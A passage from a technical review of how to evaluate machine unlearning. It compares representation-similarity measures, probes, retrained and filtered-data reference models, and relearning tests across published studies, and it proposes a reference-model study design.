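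TOFU would suit these comparisons because using a small model makes it practical to train many reference models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) includes TOFU experiments on several original one-billion-parameter Llama models trained with the same recipe, but the evaluation again relies on output scores. Success on TOFU would also not show whether an edit can remove knowledge from pretraining, which Khan and colleagues warn may be harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge.

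### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* examines the activations of edited language models in more detail than most studies, but compares them with those of the original model. Its main experiments removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen-2.5-7B. The edits covered a single removal request or up to 100 in a row. Each edited model then underwent relearning, a short round of training on about as much data as the edit had removed.

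Besides CKA and the cosine between first principal components, the study uses two other measures:

- **Mean PCA distance** is how far the edit moved the average activation within the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over the layers. It can detect a shift common to all inputs, which CKA misses.
- **Fisher information** is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct text with respect to each weight. It shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in that weight.

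After one request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 58.2% at the highest learning rate tried. CKA with the original stayed close to 1 in every layer, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. The effects of 100 requests depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: edited, relearned | Retain-set accuracy: edited, relearned | Mean PCA distance: edited, relearned |
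|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8%, 80.8% | 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 133, 105 |

The original model scored 65.5% on the retain set. The edit ruined the model at all three learning rates, but the damage was reversible at the lower two. At the highest rate, CKA stayed low after relearning and the Fisher information of most weights shrank permanently. The study concludes that accuracy alone can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from a destroyed model, and the table supports this. However, the tables list only one learning rate for each edit and its relearning run. If both runs used that rate, relearning at the highest rate may also have damaged the model.

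A developer would want forgetting to be irreversible and to leave the rest of the model intact. The study found only what it calls a seemingly irreversible case, using a method that updates just the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell, to 55.9%.

That model relearned from retained data, which is a much weaker test than relearning from the forget set. In another experiment, a model edited by gradient ascent recovered fully when it relearned from the whole forget set, but it reached only 11% with retained data amounting to 30% of the forget set's size, and 45% with 60%. The seemingly irreversible edit also had a mean PCA distance of 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of a model in the table that recovered completely, so the distance didn't distinguish the two cases.

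We also can't compare distances across models, because they depend on the size of each model's activations. After gradient ascent at the lowest rate, Qwen3-14B had a distance of 25.9 and a forget-set accuracy of 75%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 1.8 and an accuracy of 0.1%.

The larger gap in the study is that it has no comparison model trained without the target abstracts. It treats a CKA near 1 with the original model as a sign that forgetting was superficial. But removing a few abstracts from an enormous pretraining collection would probably change a model's general representation very little, so even a perfect edit might have a CKA near 1 with the original. Very large activations at a few tokens could also keep the score high.

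The study also concludes that durable erasure requires substantial change to the representation. This is true of the edits it tested, but a model never trained on the content might still be close to the original. We also don't know how accurate such a model would be on the forget set, though it would almost certainly score well above zero, since it could use general knowledge of scientific writing and code. The study includes TOFU, where producing a retrained reference model takes only one more round of fine-tuning, but there too it reports the distance from the original model.

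*One Modality to Forget Them All* has the same limitation. It reports debiased CKA between the edited and original models on 100 examples each of harmful and safe text and images. Scores stayed near 1 until the last layers, then fell most sharply for harmful inputs of the type used in the edit. This shows where the edit changed the model's representations, but not whether a model never trained on harmful material would differ from the original in the same layers.

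### Activation distance to a retrained reference

Khan and colleagues did compare their picture-question models with a retrained reference, using a layer of the language model inside. If *a*(*x*) is the second-to-last decoder layer's activations for forget question *x*, averaged over tokens, their activation distance is

AD = average over *x* of ‖*a*_edited(*x*) − *a*_reference(*x*)‖

The distance compares the models unit by unit, which is reasonable here because the two models share a checkpoint and about 99.9% of their weights. Unlike CKA, the distance detects uniform scaling and shifts common to all inputs. It has no fixed maximum, so Khan and colleagues judged each edited model's distance from the reference against that of the unedited original.

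Besides checking that the originals had memorised the forget set, they tested whether the scoring rule could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One common rule, which accepts any answer that contains the correct letter anywhere, failed. When the prompt didn't list the answer options, a model with no extra training scored 87% against the correct letters and 84% against deliberately wrong ones. On MMBench, this rule would have shrunk the original's lead over the reference on the forget questions from 18 points to 4, making it look as if there was almost nothing to forget.

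Most of the 170 edited models that stayed accurate on the retained questions moved away from the reference model's output probabilities as well as its activations. Only 65 came closer to those probabilities than the original model was.

Among these 170 models, lower forget-set accuracy went with a larger activation distance (rank correlation −0.57). This could mean that edits suppress answers by moving in the wrong direction, but stronger edits would also lower accuracy and increase the distance whatever their direction. When Khan and colleagues compared only models edited at the same learning rate, they found a correlation of −0.51 at the middle of three rates and no significant correlation at the other two.

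A further experiment suggests that activation distance is a poor guide to what remains in a model. The first original models had mostly memorised questions in one form, so Khan and colleagues trained new ones on four orders of the answer options. They looked at forget questions that the edited models got wrong in the usual order. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the edited models answered 25% of these correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. Yet the distance gave nearly the same result whether or not the edits had left recoverable answers. Across the two benchmarks, 25 of the 26 edited models that stayed accurate on retained questions were farther from the reference than the original was.

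Khan and colleagues used only one of several valid references, and a single reference can make an edit look better than it is. Dolgova and colleagues found that independently retrained ResNet-56 image networks had much lower CKA with one another than retrained models did in their other experiments. One edited model was as similar to the chosen reference as another retrained model was, or slightly more similar. Training more references would be practical in Khan and colleagues' setting, since they trained each model on a single consumer graphics card.

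### Models pretrained on filtered data

For knowledge learned in pretraining, the closest available counterfactual is a model pretrained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. One filter removed only the articles classified as biology. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

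The two filters produce different reference models. A model trained with the weaker filter can still learn some biology from medical articles, while the stricter filter also removes much knowledge that nobody wanted to delete. An evaluator has to decide in advance which reference model an edited model should match. The similarity between the two reference models would show how much this choice matters.

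Another option is to filter individual tokens instead of whole articles. For example, training could skip the predictions for a passage about viruses in an article about a hospital and use the rest. The counterfactual model would then miss less of the harmless text. But if the skipped passage stays in the article as context, the model can still use it to predict later words, so it may learn some of the content.

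Shilov and colleagues also edited an unfiltered model with RMU, which pushes activations on target text towards a random vector. They compared the models by their error on biology and other topics, and by how much biology text it took to return their biology error to the unfiltered model's level. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the model with the weaker filter and 92 million for the one with the stricter filter. The edited model was therefore not equivalent to either filtered model, but these results don't show which layers differed or how.

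*Deep Ignorance* provides the same kind of comparison at a larger scale. Its models include an unfiltered original, several filtered versions, and a version of the original edited by circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text differ from their original values. The strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from the final stage. The circuit-breaking edit acts on every fifth layer from 5 to 30, so any change in similarity at those layers would partly be a direct result of the training objective. An evaluator should also examine the layers in between.

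### The missing comparison

No published study appears to use CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance to compare an edited language model with a twin pretrained on filtered data. The closest work either uses a different reference for comparison or addresses a different question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses cosine similarity to compare how versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including an edited one, represent the same question in different languages. It cautions that similarity between layers doesn't directly measure whether a model can retrieve knowledge.

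Two other studies suggest that the missing comparison is feasible and show what it would have to control for. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages. The models' CKA on matched text rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while shuffled baselines stayed near zero. So CKA can detect shared structure in separately trained language models, but it depends on how much text they trained on. A filtered model should therefore train on as many tokens as the original, with other text replacing the removed documents.

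*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar with 30 random seeds. Models that first trained on part of the grammar ended up more similar to one another than models that trained on the whole grammar from the start. Changing the training data can therefore change the normal variation between seeds, so an evaluator should measure that variation among the filtered models rather than the originals.

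A suitable study could use models about the size of Shilov and colleagues':

1. Train four originals and four models without biology, all with different seeds. Also train four models without an unrelated topic that takes up the same share of the data, such as sport.
2. Check that the originals are less similar to the biology-free models than those are to one another on biology passages. The sport-free models should not show the same gap, or the score may be measuring the effect of removing any text at all.
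3. Edit each original with at least two methods, one that changes activations directly and one that works through the model's answers.
4. Run several thousand passages through every model, including biology, neighbouring subjects such as medicine, and unrelated topics. Use the same rule for all models to exclude tokens with extreme activations.
5. Compute debiased CKA and Procrustes distance at layers chosen in advance. Test whether the edited models differ from the biology-free ones, and separately whether any shortfall in similarity is within a stated margin.

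Training a model with 254 million parameters on 5 billion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly five hours on one H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed, so all twelve pretraining runs would take less than three days. The *Deep Ignorance* models could then show whether an edit has similar effects in a larger model, although measuring normal variation at that size would require several filtered models trained with different seeds.

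## Whether similarity scores track what a model knows

Evaluators can be wrong to infer that the target content is gone when an edited model closely matches models retrained without it, or that some of the content remains when the model doesn't match. These are the conclusions they usually want a similarity score to support. Even a retrained model's features can make a class it never saw easy to recover, so a match can show at most that the edited model holds no more of the content than a retrained model does.

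### Identical outputs with a hidden detector

As mentioned earlier, Yong and colleagues prove that matching outputs don't guarantee matching features by adding a vector *z* to a retrained model's features for every forget image and no others. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten class scores, so there are at least 502 independent directions for *z* that don't change any score. If *W* is the last layer's weight matrix, then *Wz* = 0, and the scores for a forget image with features *h* stay the same:

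*W*(*h* + *z*) = *Wh* + *Wz* = *Wh*

Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest and use it only to justify looking beyond outputs. The same construction is also a good test of similarity scores. If the forget set is every airplane, a network that adds *z* only to airplanes must be able to tell them from everything else, so it must contain an airplane detector that its last layer doesn't use.

We can work out how CKA responds in a simple case. Suppose the retrained model sorts the nine retained classes into tight, equally spaced clusters and scatters the airplanes evenly among them, so its features contain no information about which images are airplanes. The evaluator uses equal numbers of photographs from all ten classes. If *t* is the length of *z* divided by the distance between two clusters, linear CKA between the two models is

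CKA = 1/√(1 + 0.328*t*⁴)

| Length of *z* relative to the distance between clusters | CKA on all ten classes | CKA on airplanes only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1 |

A linear probe could pick out the airplanes perfectly in all four cases. The mixed score depends on the marker's size, while the amount of leftover content stays the same. The airplanes-only score is completely unaffected by the marker because centring removes it.

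A mixed score of exactly 1 would rule out the marker. *POUR* argues for CKA partly on the grounds that the score depends only on how inputs relate to one another. If those relations are identical, the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, a uniform scaling and a shift, so a probe could learn the same things from either set. But this guarantee covers only the inputs and layer tested, and it doesn't extend to scores near 1, which are the best an evaluator can hope for in practice.

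Two models can have very similar representations and still give opposite answers. Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, built two classifiers of cats and dogs on the same frozen network. One learned the true labels and the other learned reversed labels, each from a different subset of the network's features. The CKA of the full feature sets was 0.99, while the rank correlation between the two classifiers' outputs was as low as −0.95. A high CKA is expected here because the features came from the same frozen network. Editing only a model's last layer can likewise change its answers without changing the representations in earlier layers.

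Yellapragada also compared ordinary trained networks of seven architectures. Higher CKA usually meant more similar outputs, with a correlation of −0.75 between CKA and the difference in outputs. When Yellapragada compared networks with their own earlier versions from training, the relationship was close to linear, but its slope depended on the architecture. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much behaviour has changed from the drop in CKA alone.

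### Low scores without leftover content

A low score can come from a change that has nothing to do with the target. Suppose a layer uses nine directions with equal variance, and an edit triples the activations along the one that separates ships from trucks. If the next layer's weights for that direction shrink to a third, the network's outputs stay the same. Linear CKA between the two versions of the layer is 17/(3√89), or 0.60, about the same as the forget-set score between Yong and colleagues' original and retrained models.

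Davari and colleagues point out that shifting a group of inputs is just as harmless if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift. The networks they trained to reach chosen CKA values suggest that many harmless changes are possible in practice.

General damage also lowers the score, as it did for the model edited with UNSIR. So a low score can show that the edited model doesn't match the retrained ones, but not why. To show that content remains, the evaluator has to find more of it in the edited model than in the retrained ones.

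### Grading the measures against behaviour

These constructed cases show what can happen, but not how often it does. Ding and colleagues measured how well similarity scores track differences in behaviour across thousands of real representations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as the random seed or the layer.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
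3. For every other representation, compute its dissimilarity to the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

The most accurate representation serves as the reference because two weak models can have the same low accuracy while making different mistakes. Similarly, two models that both fail on airplanes may have little else in common.

| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
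|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed (BERT) | Probe accuracy at matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed (BERT) | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
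| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (ResNet-14) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The high correlations come from tests with very large differences, such as those between an early and a late layer or between a full representation and one with nearly all its components deleted. An edited model and a retrained one usually differ much less. They have the same architecture and similar accuracy on most inputs, and the evaluator wants to know whether they differ in one narrow ability. The last four rows are closer to this situation, and their correlations range from 0.57 to almost zero.

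The third row is the most encouraging. The 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on ordinary sentences only, so the scores reflected part of this difference even without inputs that would expose it. Ding and colleagues suggest that the weaker results in the later tests may be due to smaller differences in accuracy, or to the difficulty of accounting for two kinds of random seed at once.

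Projection-weighted CCA did best in two of the rows, but its sensitivity to the random seed matters more for unlearning. Ding and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to CCA largely ignoring how much variance a direction has. The low-variance directions contain much of the random noise from training, and CCA may give them too much influence. Each layer passes most of this noise on to the next, so layers of one network share it, but two separately trained networks do not.

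An edited model starts from the original's weights, so it also shares this noise with the original. Projection-weighted CCA would therefore tend to give the two a high similarity score even after a perfect edit.

### ReSi

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this kind of grading to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the six tests follow Ding and colleagues in using behaviour as the standard. They check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four rely on how the researchers made the models:

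- Some models learned from correct labels and others from labels that were partly or wholly random.
- Some models had training data with artificial shortcuts that gave away the label, and the shortcuts were more reliable for some groups of models than for others.
- Groups of models trained with different amounts of data augmentation, which means altering the training examples to make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes.
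- Layers of one model should be less similar the farther apart they are.

In the first three of these, a good measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two models from different groups. The label and shortcut tests come closest to unlearning because they check whether a measure can detect differences in what models learned from. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The prediction column contains rank correlations. In the other two columns, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

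| Measure | Different predictions: BERT, ResNet-18 | Different labels: BERT, ResNet-18 | Different shortcuts: BERT, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.38, 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.43, 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.47, 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.99 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.35, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |

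Linear CKA separated the image networks perfectly in both tests, which is good evidence that it can detect differences in training data. It did much worse with BERT, scoring 0.38. With five groups of five models, random scores would average about 0.17, so this is better than guessing but far from reliable. Both tests also changed the training data far more than a typical deletion request would, since completely random labels affect every record and a forget set may contain only a few.

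No measure did well everywhere. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first for image networks, although researchers rarely use it for them. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

Preprocessing also had a large effect. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on the BERT label test when each matrix was first divided by its overall length, and 0.86 without that step, so much of the difference between those models was apparently in the size of their activations. CKA and normalised Procrustes distance would miss a trace of the target content that was only in activation size.

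*ReSi* tests only the last hidden layer, and its designers acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. Two models from the same group could therefore use different internal processes, and a measure that correctly separated them would receive a lower score.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with model stitching, a more direct test of function. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then check how well the combined network performs. The paper describes CKA as harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. It also repeats both measurements on altered inputs that one of the networks responds to as it does to the originals, and finds that CKA can then differ considerably from the stitching result. When stitching is used to evaluate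 unlearning, though, the connecting layer might learn to repair a mismatch that the evaluator wants to find.

### Similar geometry from different mechanisms

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about what a high RSA score shows. Image classifiers often score highly in comparisons with the visual cortex, and many papers conclude that they are good models of biological vision. But the same networks fail to account for most results from psychological experiments on vision. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to show that two systems that classify objects can easily get a high RSA score. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, also by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, examines why RSA gives contradictory results.

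A confound in the pictures can produce a high RSA score for two systems that rely on different features. Suppose one system recognises cats and trucks by their shape, while another uses only the background. If every cat is on a carpet and every truck is on a road, both systems will group the cats together and the trucks together, and RSA will be high. Photographs of cats on roads would reveal the difference. Dujmovic and colleagues therefore recommend studies that manipulate images on theoretical grounds.

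Suppose an edit trains a model to label cats as dogs. The edited model may still recognise cats and then place their representations near those of dogs, whereas a model retrained without cats places them there because most cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The two models' representations could be very similar on ordinary photographs. An evaluator could tell the models apart with photographs of cats that don't look much like dogs, such as a cat curled up and seen from behind. The retrained model would probably scatter these among several classes, while the edited model would still put them with the dogs.

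Two further papers question whether similarity scores can identify mechanisms. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves the mechanism undetermined, partly because the result depends on the choice of similarity measure. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* finds that a small, unrepresentative group of units can produce similar results, and concludes that standard measures can't distinguish networks with the same circuits from networks that only produce the same overall output.

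The right comparison arguably depends on the hypothesis. Researchers who want to match individual neurons or circuits need a different test from those who want to predict how a system responds to new stimuli. For a deletion request, the mechanism may not matter if the edited model contains no more recoverable information about the target content than a retrained one. It matters more if somebody will fine-tune the model or use it on unusual inputs, where two mechanisms that produced the same results on the test inputs can produce different ones.

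### Probes and class means

Direct tests try to extract the target content from the features. Gao and colleagues used linear probes and a simpler classifier that requires no gradient training. It averages the features of each class and assigns a photograph to the class with the nearest average. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, the two tests gave these accuracies on the missing class:

| Model | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
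|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained | 77% | 47% |
| Random labels | 92% | 80% |
| SalUn | 93% | 94% |
| UNSIR | 85% | 63% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 55% |
| NegGrad+ | 67% | 52% |

On both tests, the models edited with random labels, SalUn or UNSIR retained more information about the class than the retrained model did. The models edited with SCRUB or NegGrad+ scored below the retrained model on the probe but above it on class means. Retraining apparently leaves the class easy to separate with a trained boundary but no longer clustered around one average, and these two edits only partly reproduced that.

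Gao and colleagues also explain how an edit can leave a class intact in the features while the model never predicts it. In a fully trained classifier, the features of each class's images cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards the average. They prove that, if the averages stay fixed, the best response to gradient ascent on one class is to reverse that class's weights so that they point away from its average. In practice, most of the tested methods looked about as successful when they updated only the last layer as when they updated the whole network. Similarity scores and probes give the same result for last-layer edits, because the features they measure haven't changed.

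Probes need a retrained model for comparison as much as CKA does. In the CIFAR-100 experiment where the retrained model's probe accuracy on the missing class was 85%, all seven edited models scored between 67% and 79%. They would all appear to know less about the class than the retrained model, but so would the unedited original, at 75%. The probe on the retrained model may be assigning too many photographs to the missing class. On CIFAR-10, replacing the retrained model's last layer with a probe lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 95% to 90%, while the same change didn't affect the original's accuracy. With 20 classes removed from TinyImageNet, the retrained model scored 30% and the edited models 55% to 64%, a much clearer difference.

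Probe accuracy also depends on how the evaluator trains the probe. Yong and colleagues measured 45% probe accuracy on a retrained CIFAR-10 model, while Gao and colleagues measured 77%. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten passes at a low learning rate, which may explain much of the difference. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing, and every model being compared needs a probe trained the same way.

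An edit can remove more information about a class than retraining without it does. Gao and colleagues modified several edits by replacing the last layer's weights with the class averages, so that an edit could no longer succeed by changing the direction of those weights. This lowered UNSIR's probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31%, which would be an improvement if the aim is to stop anyone from building a detector for the class, but is a mismatch by the counterfactual standard. The change didn't work for random labelling or SalUn, whose modified versions still had probe accuracies of about 85% and classified about 80% of the forgotten class correctly.

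Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index measures how much of the target content remains in an edited model. At each layer, it estimates how much information the edited model's features carry about whether an input belongs to the forget set, and subtracts the retrained model's amount. It then adds up these differences across layers and divides by the same total for the original model. A value of 0 matches the retrained model, and 1 means the edit removed none of this information on balance.

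Harmless stretching of unrelated features shouldn't affect this index, and in principle the index would detect the hidden marker at any size. But estimating the information requires training another network, so the index can depend on training choices, as a probe's results can. Gao and colleagues point out that both this index and CKA also require a retrained model.

### Similarity, probing and relearning on the same models

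Gao and colleagues object to relearning tests because features learned from other classes make relearning easy. Comparing the edited model with retrained models answers most of this objection, since the retrained models also have transferable features.

Yong and colleagues fine-tuned models on five airplane photographs and counted the passes until accuracy on new airplanes reached 90%. Together with their probes, this allows a comparison of three kinds of evidence on the same edits:

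| Model | Forget-set CKA | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Runs that relearned | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| POUR-P | 0.63 | 83% | – | – | – |
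| Boundary Shrink | 0.44 | 49% | – | – | – |
| UNSIR | 0.02 | 54% | – | – | – |

All three tests agree for SSD and POUR-D. The edited models' features differ from those of retrained models and make airplanes easier to find, and the edited models relearn airplanes faster while staying accurate on other classes. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a low similarity score can accompany recoverable content.

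SCRUB is harder to interpret. Its probe accuracy was almost the same as the retrained model's, and Gao and colleagues also found the two models to be close, but its CKA was lower than the unedited original's. SCRUB seems to have changed the features in a way that retraining doesn't, without leaving airplanes any easier to separate. Its fast relearning doesn't contradict this, because a model with 90% accuracy on airplanes and 0% on everything else is probably labelling nearly every photograph as an airplane, which takes no knowledge of airplanes.

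For Amnesiac, the two tests disagree in the opposite direction. A probe could recover the class fairly well, but fine-tuning on five photographs never did. The probe was trained on all the labelled training data, so it could find information that five examples were too few to reveal. Failure to relearn the class is therefore weak evidence that the content is gone.

Across the seven edits, the rank correlation between forget-set CKA and probe accuracy is 0.32. If CKA tracked leftover content, we would expect a strongly negative correlation, because the models most similar to the retrained ones should retain the least of that content. Seven edits are too few to establish a positive relationship, but one is plausible because a destructive edit reduces both the original model's moderate similarity to retrained models and its information about airplanes, while an edit that changes the features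 only slightly preserves both.

The relearning comparison has two weaknesses, even for SSD and POUR-D. The edited models' last layer had once recognised airplanes and the retrained models' last layer never had, so some of the difference in speed could come from that layer instead of the features. The retrained models also lost much of their accuracy on other classes, so they too may have reached 90% partly by overusing the airplane label. An evaluator could reduce both problems by giving every model a new last layer, including retained photographs in the fine-tuning data, and counting a model as recovered only when it is accurate on both airplanes and the other classes.
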